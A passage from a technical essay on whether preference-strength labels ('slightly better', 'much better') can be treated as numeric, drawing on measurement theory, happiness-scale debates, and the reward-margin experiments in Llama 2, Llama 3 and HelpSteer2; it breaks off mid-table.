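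The yes-or-no answers' good results are less surprising because averaging them gives graded scores. Four answers have five possible averages, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and more answers give finer steps. Thurstone had relied on the same principle when he turned choice proportions into distances.

These experiments measured how well each method detects a difference, not how accurately it measures the size. Jon Sprouse addressed size in 2011 by adapting the tests from psychophysics to sentences. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, report that people could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability. Even commutativity, which had held for loudness, failed. They suggest this may be because acceptability has no meaningful zero, since it is unclear what a sentence with no acceptability would be. People also used a small set of round numbers, often multiples of five or ten, as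 if they were using an ordinary rating scale with no top.

The ranking of sentences by acceptability is much more robust across methods. *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory* (Dillon and Wagers, 2019) concludes that when one method finds one type of sentence more acceptable than another, other methods generally do too, with high reliability.

### Asking how much better one answer is

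Annotators who choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are giving a category rating of a difference. Birnbaum's results give this format some support. If people naturally judge differences, and their ratings are roughly proportional to those differences, the labels may be closer to equally spaced than Stevens would have expected. But Birnbaum's judges compared the members of a small, fixed set with one another, so they could learn the largest and smallest gaps. Annotators see a stream of unrelated prompts. An annotator whose recent pairs were nearly all close may choose "much better" for a gap that a colleague used to lopsided pairs would label "slightly better". The meaning of a label can also drift as the models that write the answers improve.

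Asking annotators for numbers would not remove the problem. "Twice as good" has no clear meaning when answer quality has no natural zero, just as "twice as acceptable" has no clear meaning for sentences. And if Birnbaum's exponential rule applied, an annotator who said "twice as good" for a gap of one unit would say "16 times as good" for a gap of four. A developer who used those numbers as reward differences would make the second gap eight times as large as the first, when it should be four times as large.

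The gap in quality between two answers has a natural zero, a tie, so one gap can be twice another, just as one temperature difference in Celsius can be twice another. People may be able to judge such ratios. Among the exceptions to Torgerson's view, Ellermeier and Faulhammer cite a 1989 study, with Birnbaum as an author, in which people used different operations to judge ratios and differences of distances on a mental map. Those distances also start from zero. Whether people can do the same with the quality of written answers is an open question, and the usual annotation form shows one pair at a time, so it doesn't collect judgments of the ratio between two gaps.

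Developers could still use the logic of Narens's test by collecting strength labels for A against B, B against C, and A against C on many prompts. If "slightly better" stands for a roughly fixed amount, then whenever A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, the label for A against C should be about the same on tax prompts as on poetry prompts. If that label is usually "better" on one kind of prompt and "much better" on the other, no single set of numbers for the labels can be right for both.

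## The dispute over treating rating scales as interval data

Annotators usually choose labels rather than give ratios, and analysts then number the labels and add or average the numbers. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over whether this is legitimate for ratings, and economists who study happiness surveys later took up the same argument.

### Stevens's rule

Stevens gave each type of scale a list of permissible statistics. An ordinal scale allows medians and percentiles, while means, standard deviations and comparisons of differences need at least an interval scale. He permitted a statistic only if its result still holds after any change to the numbers that preserves the scale's meaning. Suppose five annotators answer "slightly better", "slightly better", "better", "much better" and "much better". The median is "better" under any coding that keeps the labels in order, but the mean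 depends on the coding, as in the earlier example of the two assistants.

Stevens acknowledged that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them often gave useful results anyway. He thought banning the practice would probably serve no good purpose, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

### Lord's football numbers

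Frederic Lord worked on test scores at the Educational Testing Service. In a memorandum, *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952), he called the objection to applying ordinary statistics to such scores a "libel" on them. He answered the objection with a parable in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953).

A retired professor sells two-digit cloth numbers from a vending machine to football teams, whose players wear them so that spectators can identify them. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor asks a statistician whether someone has tampered with the machine. When the statistician averages the numbers, the professor objects that football numbers can't be added. The statistician dismisses the objection because "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The machine's original stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard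 deviation of 16, and the freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. Means of random samples that large have a standard deviation of 16/√1600, or 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is ten standard deviations below the original mean. Whatever the distribution of the numbers, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred samples.

The arithmetic treats numbers that only identify players as quantities, yet it reaches a sensible conclusion. Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, replied that such calculations give "precisely meaningless" information about the players. For example, three players who wear 2 do not add up to one who wears 6.

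Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explained why the conclusion still makes sense. It concerns the machine, not the players. The average of the numbers in a machine measures the machine's bias towards low numbers on an interval scale. If someone draws alternately from two machines, for example, the bias of the mixture is halfway between theirs. The statistician therefore obeyed Stevens's rule.

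The same distinction applies to strength labels. Suppose the average code on an annotation form rises after a new team of annotators starts work. A test on the averages can show that the two teams fill in the form differently, whatever the codes mean, but not how much the quality gaps between the answers have grown, because nobody has shown that the codes measure quality in equal steps.

Lord accepted much of this. Zand Scholten and Borsboom report that in a 1954 follow-up he recommended statistics that use only order when a conclusion about an ordinal property should not depend on the choice of scale. Opponents of Stevens's rule kept citing the parable, but by 2009 other authors had cited the follow-up only three times.

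### When a recoding can reverse the result

Suppose model A wins one comparison as "much better" and loses two as "slightly better". If we code the three strength labels as 1, 2 and 3 and count losses as negative, A's total is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. If we code them as 1, 1.2 and 1.4, the labels keep the same order, but A's total becomes 1.4 − 1 − 1 = −0.6, so A loses overall.

To see when this can happen, count A's wins and losses at each strength or above.

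| Strength | A's wins | A's losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" or stronger | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| "Better" or stronger | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| "Much better" | 1 | 0 | +1 |

A's total is the sum of the entries in the last column, each multiplied by the size of its step. The steps go from a tie to "slightly better", then to "better", then to "much better". Their sizes are 1, 1 and 1 in the first coding, and 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in the second.

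Every step is positive, so A is ahead under every order-preserving coding if the last column has at least one positive entry and no negative ones. That would be the case if A had lost only one comparison, which would make the column 0, +1, +1. When the column contains both signs, as it does here, some codings put A ahead and others put it behind. A is ahead only if "much better" counts for more than twice as much as "slightly better", and we can't determine that from the labels alone.

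This test assumes that a tie counts as 0 and that a win and a loss with the same label cancel out. The assumption is reasonable because swapping the two answers on the form turns a win into a loss with the same label.

Statisticians call the general condition stochastic dominance. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that it matters more than the choice of statistical test. They cite Jamieson (2004), among others, for the usual advice to use tests that need only the rank order of the answers. But these tests also reduce each group to a typical answer, which can conceal a split.

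In their hypothetical example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad. Among the Marines, 40% answer "never" and 30% answer "always", compared with 5% and 20% of the students. If we code the five answers from 1 to 5, the students have the higher average, 3.62 against 2.75, and they would also rank as sadder in a rank test. But if we code "always" as 20 and keep the other codes the same, the Marines have the higher average, 7.25 against 6.62. Neither group is sadder across the whole scale, because the Marines choose both "never" and "always" more often than the students do.

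### Averages that mislead

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, on which people rate their agreement with a statement. According to *Ordinal Models*, a tutorial, 68 of these articles analysed ordinal data, and all 68 treated the ratings as interval data.

Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ratings as interval data can lead researchers to find a difference where none exists, miss a real difference, or reverse the direction of one. Averaging several ratings of the same thing doesn't remove these errors, and no check that treats the ratings as interval data reliably detects them.

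Average ratings can rank two assistants in the wrong order even when the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5, and the score rises by one point when quality passes 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The quality of each assistant's answers follows a normal curve, with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for assistant C, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for assistant D. D's answers are better on average, but their ratings average only 4.2, while C's average 4.6. D's best answers can't score above 5, and its worst ones still pull the average down. Strength labels have a similar ceiling, since no label is stronger than "much better".

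Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that a normally distributed variable underlies the ratings and estimate the cut-points between labels. With enough ratings, such a model would detect D's lead.

Researchers who evaluate computer-generated text have had the same dispute. They often ask people to rate passages, then rank the systems that wrote them by average rating. These studies tend to have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference. Simulations that compare the usual interval analysis with an ordered-probit model suggest that treating the ratings as interval data reduces their power further.

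Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) also objected that average ratings reflect people's preferences only if the ratings track utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome. They showed that Likert ratings can break this condition so badly that the averages reverse the true preference. Adding more raters would not help, because the error comes from the scale.

The psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that psychologists usually assume the attributes they study come in amounts, and seldom test this assumption. An attribute might have only an order, and there would then be no correct spacing of the labels for a statistical model to recover. Thurstone's additivity test is valuable because data can fail it. A good fit to an ordered-probit model is weaker evidence, since with few labels and few groups the model can fit almost any set of answers.

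### Happiness surveys

Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that assuming a normal curve shifts the problem without solving it. American surveys often ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". In one of Bond and Lang's invented examples, two groups answer as follows.

| Group | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
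| A | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Any scoring that keeps the three answers in order gives group A an average at least as high as group B's. But if we fit a normal curve to each group, with the cut-points at 0 and 1, group A's mean is −0.18 and group B's is −0.14, so B appears happier. Group A's curve is wider because more of its people gave the top answer. More than half of each group is below 0, so widening the curve lowers the mean.

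Bond and Lang then prove that if happiness in two groups follows normal curves with different spreads, stretching part of the underlying happiness scale can always reverse the order of the two means. Nobody's answer changes, because the stretching moves the people and the cut-points together, so the data fit both versions equally well. Only exactly equal spreads would prevent the reversal. The proof also covers many other standard curves.

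In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this reasoning to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about the shape of the underlying distribution. Where surveys had enough answer options, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups place the cut-points in the same positions. Assuming a distribution from the normal family, they rejected the hypothesis of shared cut-points in every case.

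One of the nine findings is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. Average happiness falls slightly as national income rises if happiness is assumed to follow a normal curve, but it rises if the assumed curve has a long enough tail of very unhappy people.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reanalysed this case by changing only the numbers attached to the answers. As income rose, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people, by a little less than half as much. These changes have opposite effects on average happiness, as in the example with model A. The relationship between income and average happiness therefore changes sign if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times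 the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

Kaiser and Vendrik acknowledge that this ratio may be plausible. But even the most extreme coding, which makes "pretty happy" and "very happy" equal, doesn't produce a statistically significant rise in happiness. Bond and Lang obtained significant reversals because their method lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals speculative, since the survey contains no information about those differences.

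Both sides are right, but about different claims. If one group's labels dominate another's, its average label is higher under every recoding that preserves their order. Concluding that the group is also happier on average requires an assumption about how happiness varies among people who share a label. Similarly, counts of strength labels can show which model has the higher total under any such coding, but not how much the comparisons labeled "much better" differ in strength.

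### How often the coding matters

Defenders of interval treatment reply that reversals are possible but rare. Labovitz (1970), in *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories*, compared different order-preserving codings, including 18 that a computer generated at random. He treated one coding as the true one, measured the error of another by the correlation between them, and found that the errors were negligible. Norman (2010) likewise argued that ordinary statistical tests are robust for Likert data.

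Two codings of the same labels can be highly correlated and still lead to different conclusions. If we give wins and losses opposite signs, the codings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1.2, 1.4 have a correlation of 0.97 across the six labels, yet they lead to different conclusions about whether model A is ahead. A robust test shows only that two sets of numbers differ by more than chance, and as in Lord's parable, it doesn't settle what the numbers measure.

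Better evidence comes from *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, in which Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers and calculated how the results change when the steps between answers are unequal. Their experiments also indicate that people's use of rating scales is only mildly nonlinear. Most results kept their direction and statistical significance, but not their relative sizes. Even modest departures from equal steps considerably changed the trade-offs the results implied.

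An earlier version, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), illustrates the difference with American survey data from 2008 to 2017, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. No order-preserving recoding can reverse the finding that unemployed people rate their lives lower. If the steps between ratings are treated as equal, the data also imply that a person would need extra income of about four times their original income to make up for unemployment, but this trade-off depends on the coding.

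Treating strength labels as roughly equally spaced is often good enough for finding out only whether one assistant is better than another overall. Reinforcement learning also depends on the relative sizes of differences in reward, so the ratio of "much better" to "slightly better" matters when the labels are used for that purpose.

### Prediction and equal steps

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defended ratings by testing whether they predict what people do. They used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years, with a total sample of about 700,000. Participants rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health from 1 to 7 in Britain and from 0 to 10 elsewhere. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether each person moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital by the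 following year.

In 9 of the 12 combinations of country and action, the single rating predicted the action better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, education, employment and marital status. The margins were mostly small. For job changes in Britain, a model with the rating explained 4.4% of the variation and a model with the other variables explained 2.0%. For house moves in Australia, the model with the other variables explained more, 22.0% compared with 19.5% for the model with the rating. People who gave higher ratings were less likely to leave, and the relationship was roughly linear, although Kaiser and Oswald found some curvature.

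This is strong evidence that the ratings carry information, but a straight line doesn't prove that the steps are equal amounts of satisfaction. Suppose the chance of moving house falls by 2 percentage points with each step up the scale. If satisfaction rises by the same amount at each step, the chance of moving falls in a straight line as satisfaction rises. If satisfaction grows with the square of the rating, from 1 to 4 to 9, the chance falls quickly at first and then more slowly as satisfaction rises. Both cases would produce the same survey data, which only show how ratings relate to actions, so the relation between ratings and satisfaction remains an assumption.

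An experiment on height avoids this difficulty, because researchers can measure height independently. According to Bond and Lang, Oswald asked people to report their own height on a continuous scale from 0 to 10. Among both men and women, the answers rose roughly in a straight line with actual height. This suggests that people can use a rating scale evenly when judging something with an agreed unit. Bond and Lang reply that happiness has no such unit, as if nobody could agree whether to measure height in centimetres or in the logarithm of centimetres.

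They accept that an outcome could supply a unit, but warn that the conclusions might depend on which outcome a researcher chose. The same would be true of strength labels. A developer could calibrate them by how often users abandon the worse answer or by how long they take to correct it. "Much better" might be worth twice as much as "slightly better" by the first measure and ten times as much by the second, so the developer would have to decide which outcome the reward should represent.

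## Llama 2's rating-based margin and its removal in Llama 3

When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023, it manually chose a number for each preference strength label. For Llama 3, a year later, it dropped the numbers but kept collecting the labels.

### The four-level question

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta had each annotator write a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and choose one. The annotator then marked the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each of these two qualities.

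Annotators may use the weakest label both when they see clearly that two answers are almost equally good and when they can't decide between two very different answers.

To use the labels, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the reward difference inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin depends only on the label. They tried two codings on the helpfulness model.

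| Label | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 |

The margin was meant to make the reward model separate two scores further when the answers differed more. Both codings have equal steps, and the large margins are the small ones multiplied by three. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of larger margins, but not whether "significantly better" should count for three times as much as "slightly better".

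Other developers have picked other numbers. Lambert describes a version in which each answer is rated from 1 to 5 and the margin is the difference between the two ratings, so a 5 against a 2 gives a margin of 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that the developers of the INF-ORM reward model had GPT-4o grade the pairs, and coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 3 and 10. The paper adapts these numbers for its own experiments and calls them margins, but multiplies the loss by them instead of subtracting them from the reward difference.

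### What a margin does to the gap

Without a margin, a pair whose preferred response scores 3 points higher has a loss of 0.05. With a margin of 3, the same pair has a loss of 0.69, which is the loss for a tie without a margin. The margin shifts the whole loss curve to the right, so raising it increases the score gap needed for any given loss by the same amount, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *GaugeVLM*.

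Each label keeps pushing the gap between two answers' rewards wider even after the gap exceeds the margin, so training doesn't place "significantly better" pairs exactly 3 apart. If d is the current gap and m is the margin, the strength of the push is the slope of the loss, σ(m − d), which lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5, half its maximum, when the gap equals the margin, and still about 0.05 when the gap exceeds the margin by 3. *APLOT* (2025), which analyses the same loss, describes the slope as vanishing as the gap grows past the margin, but it never reaches zero. So when every label for a pair favours the same answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite even with a margin.

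Conflicting labels make the best-fitting gap finite. Suppose the network can't tell apart a large group of pairs, each with one answer of type A and one of type B. Annotators prefer A in 80% of them, and every label carries the same margin. When an annotator chose A, the chosen answer leads by d, and when an annotator chose B, it leads by −d. The average loss is

L(d) = −0.8 log σ(d − m) − 0.2 log σ(−d − m)

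The loss is lowest where the forces from the two groups of labels balance:

0.8 σ(m − d) = 0.2 σ(m + d)

Writing out the logistic function and rearranging gives

4(1 + e^(−m−d)) = 1 + e^(d−m)

With no margin, the solution is e^d = 4, so d = 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. With a margin of 3, the term e^(−m−d) is less than 0.001 and therefore negligible. That leaves e^(d−3) ≈ 3, so d ≈ 3 + log 3, or about 4.10. Annotators still prefer A 80% of the time, but under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 4.10 would mean 98%, so the score difference no longer equals the log-odds of their choice.

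The same calculation for other levels of agreement shows that a margin doesn't simply add a constant to every gap.

| Share preferring A | Gap with no margin | Gap with a margin of 1 | Gap with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

A margin of 3 has no effect on the reward gap when annotators split evenly, but it makes the gap wide when there is a modest majority. The gap for a 95% majority is about seven times the gap for a 60% majority without a margin, and about two and a half times with a margin of 3. Anyone who claims that one reward difference is twice another therefore has to explain why the ratings were coded as margins in the right unit.

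The fitted reward gap can favour one response even when the average label favours the other. Suppose 80% of annotators call A "negligibly better" and 20% call B "significantly better". With the large margins, which are 0 and 3 for these labels, the average label favours B by 0.6. The fitted gap favours A by 1.12, only a little less than the 1.39 it would be with no margins. When the two rewards are equal, a label with a margin of 0 contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.5 and one with a margin of 3 contributes 0.95, so two of the weakest labels outweigh one of the strongest.

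### The ablation

Touvron and colleagues trained three versions of the helpfulness model, one with no margin, one with the small margin and one with the large margin, and measured how often each gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had chosen. They held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as test data.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
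|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The overall gain is half a percentage point or less. With about 14,000 test pairs, sampling error on each overall figure would be about 0.4 points. Comparing models on the same pairs is more precise than that, but the results have no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would recur in a second training run.

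Both margins improved accuracy most on "significantly better" pairs, by 1.3 points for the small margin and 1.6 for the large one. On the closest pairs, the small margin helped by 0.5 points and the large margin did slightly worse than none. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. But close pairs must outnumber clear ones in the test set, because overall accuracy without a margin is 62.5%, while the unweighted average across the four labels is 65.1%. A loss on close pairs can therefore cancel a larger gain on clear ones.

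The model in the top row, which was trained without the strength labels, was right on 79% of the pairs that annotators called "significantly better" and on 54.5% of the pairs they rated closest. Its accuracy on the other two labels fell in order between these. Annotators also agreed with one another more on the clearer pairs. So the labels do sort pairs by strength in some sense, but part of what they record is how consistently annotators choose the same response, which a Bradley-Terry model can already learn from their disagreements.

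Accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, so a reward model could reach 100% even if every gap between scores were the wrong size. Touvron and colleagues also had three annotators rate each answer's quality from 1 to 7, and compared these ratings with the reward scores. The average reward rose with the rating, and they described the models as well calibrated overall. This supports the order of the scores, even across prompts, but it is weak evidence about their spacing, because nobody has shown that the steps on the 7-point scale are equal.

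### Scores in two humps

The margin changed the reward scores much more visibly than it changed accuracy. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores on the test set and found that training with a margin made them more extreme, with two peaks and fewer answers in between. The larger margin made this split stronger.

This may be because the margin turns small majorities into large score differences, leaving fewer scores in the middle. In the earlier table of gaps, moving from an even split to 60% agreement widens the best-fitting gap by 2.32 with a margin of 3, compared with 0.41 without a margin.

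The two humps in the reward distribution could matter in reinforcement learning, though they don't in best-of-N sampling. An improvement that moves an answer from the lower hump to the upper one raises its reward a lot, while an equally valuable improvement within a hump raises it little. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they used, can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and called for investment in calibrating rewards. Meta added PPO only late in the process. For the first four versions of the chat model trained with human feedback, it generated several answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, which uses only the order of the scores.

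### One coding for changing answers

Over the project's 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to progress in the chat model, since annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Over the same period, Meta also brought in more annotators, asked for harder prompts and collected longer conversations.

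The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The final four batches contained 55% of the data, so most comparisons were collected when strong labels were becoming scarce.

The effect on a fixed coding depends on how annotators use the labels. If "significantly better" meant the same gap in quality throughout, the coding was as good in the last week as in the first. The average margin fell, and the large margins applied mostly to comparisons between older, weaker answers. But if annotators judged each pair against others they had recently seen, as Parducci's account of category ratings would predict, the label came to mean a smaller gap as the answers improved. A margin of 3 would then have exaggerated the later gaps relative to the earlier ones.

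The shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Meta could have tested them by mixing pairs from the first batches into the last ones, without telling the annotators, and checking whether the old pairs received stronger labels than before.

### Llama 3 drops the margin

Meta kept the Llama 2 training objective for Llama 3 but removed the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It published no accuracy figures comparing training with and without the margin.

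One plausible explanation is that a larger dataset makes explicit strength labels redundant. A network trained on more comparisons between similar pairs can learn more about the size of their gaps from how often annotators disagree. The gain in Llama 2 was also so small that even a slight drop would have made the margin not worth the effort.

Annotators for Llama 3 still graded every choice on four levels, the lowest of which was now "marginally better". Meta trained the reward model only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better". Llama 2's large margin scale would have given these pairs margins of 3 and 2, respectively. If Meta tested the margin on data filtered this way, the labels could have added little information about preference strength.

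A filter uses only the order of the labels, so Meta no longer had to decide how much stronger one label was than another. For some prompts, Meta also asked annotators to improve the answer they had chosen, which added a third rank. It then trained the reward model to score the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, without specifying by how much.

Meta's later training steps didn't need to measure how much better one answer was than another either. The reward model picked the best answer from a set of typically 10 to 30, and helped select training examples by marking those in the top quarter of scores. For the remaining preference training, Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons instead of on a reward model's scores. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO took less computing power for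 large models and performed better. The removal is therefore good evidence that the margin had stopped helping Meta rank answers, but weak evidence about whether the labels contained usable magnitude information, because Meta's training had almost no use for it.

### Strength information or any margin

A margin can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to preference strength. It increases the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so those pairs influence training for longer. A constant margin has the same effect but carries no information about which preferences are stronger. A rating-based margin should therefore be compared with a constant one of similar average size, but the Llama 2 ablation doesn't include that comparison.

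Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft made a comparison of this kind in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023). They used a hinge loss, max(0, m − (r_better − r_worse)), which is zero once the reward gap reaches the margin m. For pairs of human-written answers from Stack Exchange, they based the margin on votes. It was 1 when the better answer had ten times as many upvotes as the other, and 0.3 when it had twice as many. Pairs that included answers written by a language model had no votes, so one version of the reward model used a constant margin of 0.25 for them. Another version used margins based on GPT-4's scores for the answers, on a scale from 1 to 100.

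| Test | Constant margin | GPT-4 margins |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking Stack Exchange answers | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Ranking answers on Reddit's r/ELI5 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| Ranking web passages (MS Marco) | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Agreeing with human choices (WebGPT) | 59.9% | 61.3% |
| Preferring an answer written with sources to one written without | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| Preferring a machine-merged answer to the most upvoted human answer | 99.0% | 59.0% |

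The ranking tests give a score out of 100 for how close to the top the model places the right item. The two models nearly tie on Stack Exchange and Reddit, which is unsurprising because people wrote those answers and both models used the same vote-based margins for human answers. Elsewhere, the GPT-4 margins sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

The last row may be weaker evidence against them than it looks, because a score of 99% could be a sign of overfitting. The merged answers came from a language model, so a reward model could score very well by favouring machine-written prose. Rosset and colleagues noticed that the two versions distributed their scores differently, and took this as a sign that even large models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers. They thought GPT-4's finer scores could help prevent this. However, they also removed pairs whose GPT-4 scores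 differed by fewer than 5 points, so the two models trained on different sets of pairs and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the finer scores.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used Llama 2's loss with four similar labels. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the pairs came from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Accuracy rose from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs GPT-4 had labelled and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the standard test set.

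They then tried a margin that needed no strength labels. For each batch of training pairs, they calculated the model's average reward difference and applied it as a margin to every pair whose own difference was below average. Accuracy rose on all six datasets for all five models they tested. On the Anthropic test set, the smallest model gained 6.3 points and the others gained between 0.3 and 0.9, compared with 0.9 for the GPT-4 labels. The two methods were tested in different training runs, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but they show that a developer can get a gain of about the size usually credited to strength labels without using such labels.

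A constant margin doesn't always help, though. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model with eight losses and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferred answers. The plain Bradley-Terry loss had the highest average, 93.8. The hinge loss, with one margin for all pairs, scored 93.3. A squared-error loss, which treats the margin as a target for every pair and penalises any gap above or below it, scored 92.3. It did better than the plain loss on safety and reasoning, and most of its shortfall came from ordinary chat.

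Liu and colleagues didn't test Llama 2's version of the margin, and none of their margins used strength labels. Another reward model chose the preferred answer in 73% of their 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 chose it in 10%, and humans labeled the remaining 17%. To make its pairs, the other reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest were paired. A margin may help less with pairs chosen to be far apart in score than with a typical human dataset, where many pairs are close.

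A task with known correct margins separates the two effects most clearly. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images of computer-generated rooms, such as how far one object is from another. They could calculate from the scene how wrong each rejected answer was. They used a DPO-style loss with a margin, which scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. Across training runs, they changed only the margins.

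| Margin | Accuracy on distances (MSMU) | Accuracy on a second spatial test (QSpatial+) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Constant | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Estimated by a reward model | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Measured from the scene | 62.5% | 64.4% |

Randomly reassigning the measured margins among the pairs did about as well as using a constant margin. All the distance scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests the test had only 40 questions, so the gain from a constant margin there may be a single question. But measured margins also did best and no margin worst on the three other benchmarks in the comparison, where a constant margin added 1.2 to 1.8 points and measured margins added 4.8 to 7.7.

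Wang and colleagues also looked at the size of the gaps, which the accuracy figures for Llama 2 don't measure. On new scenes, only the model trained with measured margins consistently put wider gaps between the correct answer and answers that were further from the truth. Ordinary DPO produced nearly uniform gaps. That fits what Skalse and colleagues proved about noiseless comparisons, since the correct answer always won and the model had no disagreements from which to learn how large the gaps should be.

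So a margin loss can teach a model how far apart two answers are if the margins contain that information. In these scenes, the margins came from metres and angles. A coding of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is closer to the estimated margins in the table, which recovered about half the benefit of measured ones. Unlike those estimates, though, the coding can't be checked against a measured quality gap, because nobody has one.

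## HelpSteer2-Preference and losses weighted by strength

In 2024, the year Meta dropped the margin, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that strength labels could still improve a reward model. Their method uses the labels to decide how much each pair counts in training, instead of how far apart its two scores should be. They compared the two approaches on a dataset in which the same people had judged the same answers both one at a time and side by side.

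### Two judgments of the same answers

The separate judgments come from an earlier release, *HelpSteer2* (2024), for which Wang, Dong and colleagues collected about 10,000 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, with two answers to each. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two answers by choosing one of six options, coded from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not choose a tie, but they could declare both answers invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

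The guidelines define each strength by the kind of fault involved. "Slightly better" is for minor differences in clarity or formatting, or matters of taste, when the answers are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. "Better" applies, for example, when one answer is clearly preferable but the other is still acceptable. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct or only one follows the instructions.

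These definitions give annotators a shared meaning for the labels, but they classify faults by type rather than severity. A wrong date in a history answer and a wrong dose in a medical answer both justify "much better". Annotators who see no other difference are supposed to prefer the shorter answer, so some "slightly better" labels reflect only this tie-breaking rule.

### Agreement before and after filtering

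To get one label per pair, NVIDIA kept the three annotations closest to one another, averaged their numeric codes and rounded the result. Averaging already assumes that the labels are equally spaced. Suppose the three annotations are "slightly better", "much better" and "much better". If "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.33, which rounds to "better", which none of the three annotators chose. If they are coded as 1, 3 and 10, the average is 7, which is closer to 10 than to 3, so the pair would count as "much better".

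NVIDIA then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels still differed by more than 2 and the 22% whose average rounded to 0. That left 7,118 pairs.

To measure agreement, the team used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels, so "slightly better" against "much better" counts four times as much as "slightly better" against "better". Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than labels paired at random would.

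| Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|
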